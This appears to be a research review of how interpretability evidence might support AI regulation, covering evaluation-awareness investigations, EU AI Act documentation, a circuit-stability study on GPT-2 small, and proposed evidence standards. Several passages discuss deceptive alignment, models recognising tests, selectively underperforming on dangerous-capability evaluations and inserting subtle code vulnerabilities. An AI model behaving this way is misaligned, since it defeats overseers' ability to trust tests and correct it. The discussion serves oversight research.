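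AISI's researchers had the full written reasoning of every model, which they call crucial to the investigation, but they could not settle the matter because they had no way to verify that reasoning and lacked details of how the models were trained. Anthropic has since agreed to give METR wide-ranging access, initially for eight weeks, for an independent investigation of Anthropic's own four incidents. The access includes transcripts and employees who may share confidential information. This should help establish what happened, but testing the role of evaluation awareness also requires changing activations while the model runs.

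The same limit applies to comparisons between companies. Google has published error rates for the probes that detect cyberattack requests to Gemini. These rates support claims about how well the probes work, but not about why Gemini behaves as it does. Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all took part in the pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which assessed the risk from misaligned AI agents working inside the companies. An evaluator could compare how much their models' good behaviour depends on recognising that they are being tested only if each company allowed the same interventions on its model's activations.

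## Filing a circuit explanation under the EU AI Act

Anthropic decides how much internal evidence to publish. In the European Union, providers of some AI systems will soon have to prepare technical documentation about how their systems work, which authorities can inspect. Mahale tested whether a circuit explanation could form part of that documentation. Changing the analysis settings in ways that published software allows usually changed the resulting statement about GPT-2 small.

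### What the Act requires

The AI Act, a 2024 law, sets its strictest duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists most of them by use, including systems that assess creditworthiness, filter job applications, evaluate students or prioritise emergency patients. Annex I covers AI in products such as lifts and medical devices. The duties fall on providers, which develop a system and sell it or put it into use under their own name, and on deployers, which use the system, as a bank does with credit-scoring software it has bought.

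The EU amended the Act in July 2026. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording of the three provisions that come closest to requiring an explanation.

| Provision | Who must comply | What they must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV, point 2(b) | Provider | The system's design, including "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" |
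| Annex IV, point 2(e) | Provider | An assessment of the human oversight the system needs, including technical measures that help deployers interpret its outputs |
| Article 86(1) | Deployer | "Clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements |

A person can invoke the right in Article 86 if a decision affects them legally or in a similarly significant way and they consider that it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers the uses in Annex III except critical infrastructure.

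None of these provisions requires circuit analysis, or any other study of a network's internals. A provider could plausibly describe a credit scorer's general logic by stating its inputs, model type and training objective, and how its output becomes a score. Point 2(e) is about helping deployers read outputs. Mahale's quotation of it stops just before the words "of AI systems by the deployers", which makes it sound more like a demand to explain the model. A bank might also be able to explain a refusal by telling the applicant that two fewer missed payments would have changed the outcome. Konrad and colleagues cite such explanations as evidence that people can contest an opaque system's decisions. It is less clear how much detail authorities and courts will expect.

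The documentation duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. It attributes the delay to late technical standards and late appointment of national authorities. Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million will be able to use a simplified form of the documentation.

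It is harder to determine when Article 86 starts to apply. The article is not in the postponed chapters, so on a literal reading it has applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify the Annex III uses as high-risk don't apply until December 2027. A deployer could argue that Article 86 covers no system until then.

Glassbox, an open-source toolkit, already drafts Annex IV files from circuits. It finds the attention heads behind a model's answer and writes all nine sections of the file. Its introductory example uses the sentence about Mary and John on GPT-2, where the circuit scores 0.80 for reproducing the answer on its own and 0.37 for how much removing it damages the answer. A sample report for a credit scorer has the status "COMPLIANT", though the developers warn that the output does not guarantee compliance. The documentation for a later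 version, Glassbox AI's *Glassbox 4.4.0*, lists a sales contact in Mahale's name, so Mahale appears to have a commercial interest in the toolkit. This interest is unlikely to have produced the study's main result, which is unfavorable to such a product, but the filing test that Mahale proposes could also be sold.

### From 15,840 settings to nine statements

Mahale varied seven of the choices an analyst must make when looking for a circuit: the search objective (what the search is meant to preserve), how to ablate the connections outside the circuit, where the replacement activations come from, how to score the circuit, how good the score must be, the prompt wording, and the random sample of prompts. Every option came from published software. The full grid had 18,480 combinations, but every run with one of the seven search objectives crashed on this task, which left 15,840.

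For each combination, Mahale ranked the 32,491 connections in GPT-2 small and looked for a circuit that met the required score. Mahale found none for 8,279 combinations. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit with between 10 and 10,000 connections. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of the connections that appeared in either one.

A fixed rule, written as code before the main experiment, then turned each circuit into a statement for the person overseeing the system. The main version reports whether the circuit lies mostly in the early, middle or late layers, and whether its size is sparse, moderate or distributed. All nine possible combinations occurred. Mahale avoided using a language model to write the statements because the model's variability would have mixed with that of the circuits.

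The flip rate is the chance that two different combinations of settings, picked at random, lead to different statements. If $n_c$ of the $N$ combinations lead to statement $c$, then

$$F = 1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c - 1)}{N(N-1)}$$

The modal share is the share of combinations that lead to the most common statement:

$$\pi^* = \frac{\max_c n_c}{N}$$

Suppose ten analysts study a model, and six attribute its behaviour to early layers and four to late ones. The modal share is 60%. Of the 90 ordered pairs of analysts, 30 agree on "early" and 12 on "late". The other 48 disagree, so the flip rate is 48/90, or 53%.

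In Mahale's data, the most common statement was "early layers, distributed", which came from 3,107 of the 7,561 combinations, a modal share of 41.1%. The next most common was "late layers, sparse", at 28.5%. The flip rate was 73.2%, compared with about 89% if all nine statements had been equally common.

Mahale says the two leading statements contradict each other, and they do as descriptions of where most of the circuit lies. But they may describe parts of one process. In the usual account of this task, some heads detect the repeated name and later heads copy the other name, so a search could return "early" or "late" depending on which stage it favours. A rule that reported both stages might have produced less disagreement. A regulator who received only one of the statements would get a misleading picture of the model.

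### Fixing the metric and the size

One remedy is for a regulator to prescribe some of the settings. Mahale tested this by comparing only combinations that shared a particular choice.

| Comparison | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| All combinations | 73.2% |
| Same random sample of prompts | 73.1% |
| Same ablation method | 70.1% |
| Same metric | 59.4% |
| Layers only, any circuit size | 57.3% |
| Layers only, same circuit size | 27.1% |
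| Random circuits, layers only, same size | 38.2% |

The choice of metric affected the statements most, but fixing it still left a flip rate of 59.4%. The metric explained less than 1% of the variation in circuit size, while the ablation method and the source of replacement activations together explained most of it. A standards body that looked only at the circuits would therefore probably prescribe the ablation method, which would lower the flip rate by only three percentage points.

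Circuit size made a larger difference than any single setting. When Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits of the same size, the flip rate fell to 27.1%. This is the fairest figure for disagreement about *where* the behaviour happens, and it is still above the 20% limit Mahale had set in advance.

Random circuits of the same size disagreed more often, with a flip rate of 38.2%, so the real circuits carry some information about the model. An overall comparison gave the opposite result, 73.2% for the real circuits and 67.7% for random ones, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches all 156 of the model's attention heads and MLPs, and the rule therefore always turns it into the same statement. Mahale reports this reversal but does not treat it as evidence that the real circuits are worse than random.

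### The proposed filing threshold

Mahale proposes that a provider should be able to file a circuit-based statement only if nearly all defensible analyses lead to it. The provider would list the acceptable settings, with a published source for each, and publish the code that turns circuits into statements. It would then run every combination and calculate the modal share. With a tolerance of $\alpha$, the statement passes if

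$$\pi^* \geq 1 - \alpha$$

Mahale set tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, which require modal shares of 95%, 90% and 80%. The main statement had a modal share of 41.1%. The simplest statement for an affected person, about the part of the input that mattered most, came closest to passing. It had two possible versions and a modal share of 72.9%.

A filing would be more useful if it reported what other settings would have shown, rather than only one circuit. Regulators could then see how much the result depends on the analyst, without having to decide which method is best. A narrower robustness check can miss this dependence. Glassbox, for example, can rescore a circuit under four ways of corrupting the prompt, but it keeps the circuit the same, so it does not show whether another analyst would have found a different one.

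However, the threshold measures only agreement, and analysts can reach the same statement for bad reasons. The random circuits with 1,000 or more connections always led to the same statement, so they would pass with a modal share of 100% even though they don't show how the model works. A vague enough statement, such as "several layers contribute to the answer", would also pass because every analyst can agree with it. A provider could also raise agreement by choosing similar settings. The threshold therefore needs at least two additional checks, one that random circuits fail it and one that the statement is specific enough to be wrong.

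### How far the result can be trusted

Mahale fixed the predictions, the limits and the statement rule before running the main experiment, and published the code. The high flip rate is therefore unlikely to result from choosing a convenient analysis afterwards. The larger doubts are about which settings and circuits count as defensible.

The surviving circuits are spread unevenly across the four metrics. Only 13 of 3,960 combinations failed on comprehensiveness, which is based on how much removing the circuit degrades the model, while 3,083 failed on sufficiency, which tests how well the circuit works alone. As a result, comprehensiveness accounts for 52% of the statements. It has even more weight in the 59.4% figure, where it accounts for about 77% of the pairs that share a metric, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of combinations. A regulator who prescribed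 sufficiency might get a noticeably different flip rate.

Including the 8,279 combinations without a circuit in the total would not help the filing, because the most common statement would then account for only 19.6% of combinations. A provider who chose a combination at random would more often than not have nothing to file.

A more serious problem is that many of the circuits barely perform the task. About a third of the statements, 2,492 of 7,561, come from circuits with ten connections. The smallest circuits were right on about 51% of examples, close to the rate for guessing between two names, while the largest were right on about 95%. Few competent analysts would offer a ten-connection circuit as an explanation of the model's answers, although it might fairly describe some connections the model needs. These circuits also make up just over half of the same-size pairs, so they strongly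 affect the 27.1% figure.

Leaving out the small circuits would not remove the disagreement. When the statement included the size class, circuits of 2,000 connections had a flip rate of 57%, higher than the 45% for circuits of ten. Statements from circuits of 5,000 connections or more never disagreed, but at that size the rule also gives the same statement for random circuits. A better test would include only circuits that perform the task well alone, then measure how often their statements differ.

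The weak circuits also affect Mahale's reply to another objection. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* showed that circuits with different connections can do the same thing, so the disagreement might be only about wording. Mahale checked whether pairs of circuits got the same examples right. They agreed on 60% of examples, but circuits with their accuracy would agree almost that often by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.015. This counts against treating the circuits as interchangeable. It is weaker evidence that the *good* circuits use different mechanisms, because circuits that guess will have a kappa near zero whatever they contain, and for very accurate circuits kappa depends on whether they share their few errors.

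Mahale also chose the rule that turns circuits into statements. The flip rate varied only from 70% to 77% with different boundaries between the size classes, and none of the six versions of the statement, three for each audience, passed the threshold. But all six summarise a circuit by its layers, its size or the part of the input it reads. None describes the steps of the computation. Most researchers want those steps from a circuit, and they are arguably what "general logic" would mean if a provider chose to answer with a circuit. Statements about the steps could be more or less stable than the circuits.

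The experiment covers one task on one small model, and choosing between two names is not a regulated use. Mahale had registered a replication on Pythia-160m, a model of similar size from another family, but had not run it when the paper came out in August 2026. No results seem to have appeared by early December. Until they do, the 73.2% is best read as showing that analytic choices *can* decide the content of a filing, not as an estimate for the models that companies will document in 2027.

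### Whether deployment should depend on an explanation

Konrad and colleagues argue that regulators should not make explanation the deciding test. They accept that studying a model's internals can reveal failures that behavioural tests miss, but they use the term "open-box fallacy" for refusing to authorise a system until someone can explain how it works inside.

The first argument for limiting permission to a particular use is that a model can be good at one task and bad at a similar one. In a field experiment cited as support, AI improved consultants' work on many tasks, but on one complex task consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct answer. An explanation of the model in general would therefore not settle whether a particular use is safe.

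The second argument is an analogy with professions. Nobody needs a theory of a surgeon's brain before letting her operate. Hospitals and regulators rely on exams, supervised practice, records of outcomes, legal liability and the power to withdraw a licence. Konrad and colleagues want six similar conditions for AI: a defined area of use, independent checks on outputs, monitoring after release, a named party who is responsible, a way for affected people to appeal, and a plan for withdrawing the system. Each condition $i$ gets a score $v_i$ of 1 if the deployment $d$ meets it and 0 if it does not, and the overall result is the lowest score:

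$$\text{VC}_{\min}(d) = \min_i v_i(d)$$

A credit scorer that meets five of the six conditions but offers no appeal has an average score of 0.83. Its overall result is still 0, so the regulator should not authorise it, even if its interpretability evidence is excellent.

The AI Act is already closer to this position than to the one Konrad and colleagues criticise. For high-risk systems, it requires documentation alongside risk management, human oversight and monitoring after release. It is less clear whether institutions will enforce such conditions. Konrad and colleagues cite a review in which only 9.0% of documents for AI medical devices approved in the United States contained a prospective study of performance after release. Medicine is one of their models for good regulation, so the figure suggests that the safeguards that apply to surgeons do not automatically carry over to software.

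The main objection is that these safeguards depend heavily on observing behaviour. Barez and colleagues argue that behaviour-based safety measures are not robust to deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while pursuing others. Evaluation awareness, which Anthropic has found in Claude, would make such a model harder to catch. Konrad and colleagues acknowledge the problem, citing a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro distinguished test transcripts from real ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people, and another in which models selectively underperformed on tests of dangerous abilities.

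Surgeons also know when they are being examined, so test awareness alone does not make the analogy invalid. Regulators cope because they can monitor what happens to patients afterwards, and a bad surgeon can harm only so many of them before losing a licence. Both safeguards are weaker for some uses of AI. Copies of one model can make the same mistake in thousands of places at once, and a model that inserts subtle vulnerabilities into code may do damage that nobody traces back to it. Revoking permission afterwards works for a credit scorer whose errors show up in defaults and appeals, but much less well when the harm is hidden or irreversible.

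Konrad and colleagues respond that regulators should use several kinds of independent evaluator and report where the evaluators disagree. This helps if the evaluators have different weaknesses, but a model that recognises tests may recognise all of theirs. Their own framework offers a better answer. They say that explanation is unnecessary provided others can independently check the outputs, and their second condition includes whether evaluation stays reliable as a model approaches its overseers' abilities. If a regulator cannot trust a model's behavioural tests, the deployment should score zero on that condition and fail. Internal evidence could then matter a great deal, as one possible way to supply the missing check.

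Barez and colleagues' argument does not show that current methods can supply a circuit explanation. If Mahale's result holds for larger models, a regulator who insisted on one in 2027 might get a statement that depends mostly on the provider's settings. A narrower requirement would be easier to verify. A provider could show, for instance, that a probe detects a particular kind of deception at a stated false-positive rate on models known to deceive in that way, or that suppressing evaluation awareness does not change how the system treats applicants. Neither result would explain the system's general logic, but each would address a specific reason for distrusting its behavioural tests.

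## Published proposals for a standard of evidence

Mahale designed the filing threshold for regulators. Most other proposals are for researchers, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that researchers have often treated a first guess about what a component does as a conclusion. Some proposals call for authors to state their assumptions, some prescribe measurements, and some turn an explanation into a program or a proof that a computer can check. The claim that head 9 in layer 9 of GPT-2 small copies the name is a simple example for comparing them. This head is the strongest name mover in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

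### Stating the assumptions

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) propose applying a rule from economics to any interpretability paper that makes a causal claim. An economist who claims that a job-training scheme raised wages has to state what must be true for the data to support the claim, such as that the people who joined did not differ from the others in some unmeasured way, so that critics know what to attack. Under the proposal, interpretability researchers would state in the abstract that their claim is causal and name the strategy behind it. In the main text, they would number their assumptions and, for each important one, give a test, an analysis of what happens if it fails, or a finding that would count against it.

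The proposal lists three assumptions for Wang and colleagues' circuit: the circuit contains every pathway the model uses for the task, patching does not activate a parallel pathway, and the logit difference is an adequate measure of the behaviour. Makelov and colleagues later found that a related kind of patching can activate dormant pathways. Listing the second assumption would not have revealed this problem, but it would have given reviewers a reason to ask about it.

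Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers to support their case. None had a section on assumptions, and four did not explicitly state any. Five treated a score such as faithfulness as support for a causal claim without explaining why the score singles out the proposed mechanism, and three more did so in part. The audit is harsh on at least one paper, by Wang and colleagues. It records no test in that paper that could have counted against its assumptions, but the completeness test could have done so, and the circuit failed the hardest version of that test.

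A second audit of 30 papers also found no section on assumptions. But the coders read only abstracts and publication details, where such a section would not appear, so this result adds almost no evidence. The coders also often disagreed about whether a paper partly disclosed its assumptions (Cohen's kappa was 0.26). The evidence that authors omit their assumptions therefore comes mainly from the ten papers, which Lin and Liu chose deliberately and a single person coded.

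Joshi and colleagues propose that authors match their wording to Pearl's three levels. If a probe can read refusal from a layer, the authors may write only that refusal is decodable there. If changing the layer changes how often the model refuses, they may add that intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions, but not that it will do so on new jailbreaks. Joshi and colleagues also want authors to state which other explanations the evidence cannot rule out. For the GPT-2 head, patching supports the statement that changing its output changes the model's preference between names. Saying that the head "copies" is a stronger claim, because it describes what the head computes.

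### Review that continues after publication

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) starts with a case that disclosure might not have resolved. Two peer-reviewed papers gave contradictory explanations of how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A third paper found that both were partly right, but that their results couldn't be compared because their methods differed. Reviewers who saw only one of the first two papers had little chance of noticing this.

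Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where researchers could post replications, failed experiments, partial results and criticisms at any time. Users would debate guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. The platform would also record which assumptions each claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim when someone refutes one of them. For the GPT-2 circuit, a reader could find the original score of 87% alongside Miller and colleagues' much higher and lower scores for the same heads.

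The platform does not exist yet. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active users and has not attracted them, and that checking other people's work currently does little for a researcher's career. They hope public records of each person's reviews and replications would help. One somewhat encouraging precedent is that biology has had minimum reporting rules since 2001 for microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

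### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

Barez and colleagues propose measuring every interpretability result on five dimensions. Attribution faithfulness is whether a method's importance scores match the measured effects of interventions. Completeness is how much of the behaviour the identified components account for, and stability is whether the finding holds under new random seeds, settings and paraphrased prompts. Causal validity covers the three scores below. Human interpretability is the only dimension that requires experiments on people. Volunteers predict what the model will do on new inputs, some with the explanation and some without it, and the explanation's score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

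For the causal scores, let $M$ be the model's average performance on a behaviour $B$, such as its logit difference, and let $S$ be the set of components under study. Then

$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{with } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = \frac{M(\text{with everything except } S \text{ ablated})}{M(\text{full model})}$$

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(S,B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(S,B')|}$$

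where $s(S,B)$ is the average fall in performance on $B$ when $S$ is ablated, and the sum runs over $B$ and a set of control behaviours. If ablating a head lowers the score by 1.0 on the name task and by 0.5 on each of two control tasks, its specificity is 0.5. Barez and colleagues also require the first two scores for random components of the same number.

The formulas for necessity and sufficiency make sense only if a model without the ability scores zero. That holds for the logit difference between two names, but not for accuracy. If a model always picks the right name before an ablation and guesses afterward, it has lost the ability but still has 50% accuracy, so the necessity score is only 0.5. The benchmark by Mueller and colleagues avoids this by subtracting the score of a fully ablated network. Specificity depends just as much on the choice of control tasks. In the example, replacing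 the two control tasks with arithmetic problems that the head does not affect would raise the head's specificity to 1.

Barez and colleagues call the framework a starting point. They say that any pass mark will be somewhat arbitrary until researchers calibrate it, and that measuring all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies. Barez, Lan and Oozeer co-wrote both this framework and the proposal for a review platform, so the two proposals are not independent signs of agreement in the field.

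### Estimates that allow for early stopping

Whichever score researchers choose, they estimate it from a limited number of prompts, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* stresses. They also tend to watch the estimate while the experiment runs, but an ordinary 95% confidence interval is designed for a sample size fixed in advance. If a researcher checks ten times and stops as soon as the interval excludes a particular value, they will exclude that value about 19% of the time, instead of 5%, when it is the true one.

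Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, replaces the single interval with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals $C_n$ that satisfies

$$P(\theta \in C_n \text{ for every } n) \geq 95\%$$

where $\theta$ is the true average score. The researcher can then look after every prompt and stop at any point. The tighter of two versions works like a bet. For each possible average $m$, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets against $m$. After $n$ scores $Y_1, \dots, Y_n$, each between 0 and 1, the gambler has

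$$K_n(m) = \prod_{t=1}^{n}\big(1 + \lambda_t (Y_t - m)\big)$$

where $\lambda_t$ is a stake chosen before seeing $Y_t$. If $m$ is the true average, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches 20 units is at most 5%. The method therefore rules out any $m$ against which the gambler has made that much.

Asiaee tested this on the name task by patching heads' clean activations into corrupted runs and measuring how much of the logit difference returned. For a 13-head circuit, 102 prompts were enough to establish an average recovery of at least 90%, and 357 were enough for 95%. A simpler method that does not account for the scores' low variance needed 1,875 prompts to establish 90% and had not established 95% after 2,000.

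The three name movers alone also passed, with an estimated recovery of 96.4%, compared with 97.2% for all 13 heads. Their clean activations already contain the result of earlier steps, as with the neuron in Heimersheim and Nanda's "Nobel Peace Prize" example, so the high score does not mean they are nearly the whole mechanism. The method also limits each prompt's score to between 0 and 100%, which hides the overshooting that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee says that the method makes an estimate reliable but cannot show whether the metric captures the right thing.

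The choice of intervention also affects the result. Asiaee compared a network that reads handwritten digits with a compressed version of it, swapping some of their internal values between images. The two networks gave the same answer 98% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 56% of the time when the chance was 50%. A paper that reports an agreement rate, however precise, therefore has to specify which swaps it used.

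### Prediction before the test

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* treats prediction as the strongest test of an explanation. It describes a translation model in which an internal signal for gender could represent gender itself or only the person's profession. Both readings are reproducible, so distinguishing them requires testing the model on unfamiliar sentences, where they lead to different predictions.

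In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud (2026) proposes a three-stage procedure for testing mechanistic claims. Researchers first register a prediction and test it on models they have not seen. They then intervene on the proposed mechanism at several strengths, with controls. Finally, they freeze all their settings and check whether the claim holds under different conditions.

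Bugaud tried this procedure on small recurrent networks, an older design that carries a state from one input to the next. The mechanism was a set of state dimensions that do not vary with the input. Predictions on 300 new networks had an AUROC of 0.97, all 393 interventions had the expected effect, and the claim held in all 160 cases at 12.5 times the original scale. The procedure also rejected 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses, which is good evidence that it is not too easy to pass.

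The procedure suits claims about many networks. To apply it to a claim about one head in one copy of GPT-2, researchers would have to broaden the claim to something like "networks of this design develop a head that copies names", then train many copies to test it.

### Four axioms for an explanation

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) requires researchers to write an explanation as a program with the same number of steps as the network. The program works with symbols, such as names, while the network works with activations, so researchers also need a function $\alpha$ that translates activations into symbols, much as a probe does, and a function $\gamma$ that translates symbols back into activations.

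Let $a_i$ be the network's activation after step $i$, $h_i$ the program's version of that step, and $s_i$ the symbols the program has computed from the input by then. The explanation must satisfy four axioms at every step.

| What the researcher checks | One step alone | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Does the internal state match? | $\alpha_i(a_i) = h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1}))$ | $\alpha_i(a_i) = s_i$ |
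| Does the network's answer stay the same after a substitution? | Replace $a_i$ with $\gamma_i(h_i(\alpha_{i-1}(a_{i-1})))$ | Replace $a_i$ with $\gamma_i(s_i)$ |

Each axiom must hold on at least a share $1 - \varepsilon$ of inputs. The axioms define a valid explanation, but the evidence that an explanation satisfies them is statistical, because researchers estimate $\varepsilon$ from test examples. The right-hand column is needed because errors can add up. If each of ten steps is wrong on a different 5% of inputs, the whole explanation could be wrong on half of all inputs.

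Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that they had trained on logic puzzles. Each puzzle has ten conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and the model predicts whether any combination of true and false values for five variables satisfies all ten. They found that the first layer reads the conditions and 34 neurons in the second layer test combinations of values. They then described those neurons in two ways, one simpler than the other.

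| Description of the neurons | Neurons' state predicted wrongly | Network's answer changed by substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Simple lists of combinations | 30.9% | 0.3% |
| Decision trees | 18.2% | 1.3% |

A researcher who looked only at the answers would choose the simple description, even though it predicts the neurons' behavior considerably worse. This is a strong argument for checking the internal steps. But even the decision trees are wrong about the neurons on up to 18% of puzzles, and the axioms do not set a limit on $\varepsilon$.

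The result also depends on the translations. Palumbo and colleagues had to make the substituted neurons more active than their own threshold for "on". Without this, the substitution changed up to 25% of answers under the decision trees. On a second network, which does modular addition, the mismatch at one step was 100% when they compared numbers rounded to one decimal place. It fell to at most 0.03% when they treated internal states with the same later effects as the same.

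### How an explanation shortens a proof

Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use this as the starting point for a test. If someone understands the network, they should be able to prove nearly the same result with much less computation. The statement to prove is

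$$\text{accuracy over all inputs} \geq b$$

and the explanation is good if the proof is short and $b$ is close to the true accuracy.

"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head, trained to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. The explanation is that the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4, so if the largest number is 50, a 45 gets only about 1/480 as much attention. A proof of the model's accuracy can therefore group all the much smaller numbers together and check only the worst case, instead of checking each number.

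| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy (average) |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of what the head attends to | 2 million | 70.2% |

The researchers assume that anything the explanation leaves out takes the most harmful value possible. They therefore don't have to choose between zeros, averages and other replacements, a choice that greatly changed Miller and colleagues' scores. A bad explanation can weaken the resulting guarantee but cannot make it false. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out in *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) that the test can grade the accuracy and simplicity of explanations found by any other method.

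The grade partly reflects the skill of whoever writes the proof. Without one algebraic trick for adding two terms, the figure fell from 70.2% to 34.9%, although the explanation was the same. Still, among some proofs of similar length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

Assuming the worst case also stops the method from scaling. Suppose the right answer leads by 2 points, and ten unexplained parts of the network can each shift that lead by 0.3 in either direction. If the shifts are random, they mostly cancel and typically total about 1, so the answer stands. In the worst case they add up to 3, and the proof must count the input as an error. Gross and colleagues ran into this problem in a single layer. When they simplified each of the matrices that determine attention, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which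 made the guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why small errors cancel. One remedy they suggest is to reason about typical errors, but that would give up the certainty that makes a proof attractive.

Language models have too many possible inputs to check them all. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so there are more than $10^{70}$ possible prompts of 15 tokens. A proof also requires a formal definition of the right answer, which exists for "output the largest number" but not for "be honest".

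### "This head copies the name"

The claim about GPT-2 can mean either that the head writes whichever name it attends to or that its copying supplies the answer in sentences like the one about Mary and John. An author following Lin and Liu or Joshi and colleagues would have to choose one meaning, and the scores look very different depending on the choice.

When Wang and colleagues disabled all three name movers, the logit difference fell by 5%, which gives these heads a necessity score of 0.05. Asiaee's recovery score for three name movers is 0.964. Barez and colleagues' sufficiency score would probably be close to zero, because their test ablates everything else, including the S-inhibition heads that the name movers depend on. The same heads can therefore appear dispensable, almost fully sufficient or useless on their own. None of these results is wrong, since backup heads explain the low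 necessity score, and the other two scores differ because the name movers receive the output of the earlier steps in Asiaee's test but not in Barez and colleagues'.

These scores are weak evidence about the first meaning, since a head with backups can copy names perfectly and still be unnecessary. Such a head should also have low specificity if the control tasks involve copying names in other kinds of sentence. The most relevant evidence for the first meaning is Wang and colleagues' copying test, which is close to Palumbo and colleagues' test of whether one step's internal state matches. However, Wang and colleagues counted a match whenever the attended name was among the head's top five predictions.

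The substitution test would be a poor choice here because a false account of a head could pass it. Disabling all three name movers hardly changes the answer, so replacing one head's output with almost anything should usually leave the answer unchanged.

A proof would be the most demanding test of the first meaning. Gross and colleagues could not find a shortcut for the copying part of their networks, so they calculated what the head writes for every number. They found that for the smallest numbers, up to about 6, the number the head attended to was not always the one it promoted most. This matters only when all four numbers are that small, which happens about once in 8,000 inputs, so a test on 2,000 random inputs would probably have missed it. GPT-2 is much harder to check in this way, because by layer 9 the activation at "Mary" depends on the rest of the sentence as well as the name.

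### Cost and the objection to strict standards

| Proposal | Main cost to the researcher | Where its authors have tried it |
|---|---|---|
| Lin and Liu | Writing out assumptions and testing some | Audits of published papers |
| Joshi and colleagues | Matching wording to evidence | Pilot study of published papers |
| Lan and colleagues | Continuing to post and answer reviews | Not yet tried |
| Barez and colleagues | Five sets of measurements, including user studies | No trial of the full protocol, though many of its scores are in common use |
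| Asiaee | About 100 to 1,500 patched prompts per circuit | GPT-2 small |
| Bugaud | Hundreds of new networks | Small recurrent networks |
| Palumbo and colleagues | Translating every step in both directions | Transformers with one or two layers |
| Gross and colleagues | Designing a proof for each explanation | One-layer transformers |

GPT-2 small is the largest network on which anyone has tried one of the new tests. Asiaee's method should be easy to apply to larger models, since it needs only repeated runs and a score with fixed limits. The axioms and proofs require an explanation of every step, which nobody has for a large model.

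Some researchers object that formal standards would discourage creative work and impose rules that do not suit every project. Others think practical success is enough. The first objection is convincing against requiring user studies or a proof for every paper, but much weaker against asking authors to list their assumptions or use an interval that allows for early stopping, since these take little effort. Lan and colleagues reply that guidelines should cover only the minimum, and that nobody should rely on an auditing system before people have tested it in practice.

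A rule can also require an unreliable measure. If the field had required faithfulness in 2022, authors would have spent two years reporting a score that Miller and colleagues then found depended heavily on the ablation method. Rules that are easy to follow can fail differently, as Lin and Liu concede, because authors may paste in a standard list of assumptions without testing any. Authors can also avoid Lin and Liu's rules entirely by dropping causal language. That is reasonable if the evidence was only a correlation, but not if readers still treat the result as causal.

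Joshi and colleagues respond to the argument from practical success by asking which explanations a successful test rules out. If two explanations both predict success on a benchmark but only one predicts success in use, passing the benchmark does not distinguish between them. They ask for stricter evidence for some purposes than for others. A classifier needs only a representation in which a straight boundary still separates the two classes. Steering may require researchers to identify the group of dimensions that contains a concept, even if they cannot separate that concept from related ones. Editing a single fact requires them to isolate the individual variable, because changing a mixture of variables would also alter other facts.
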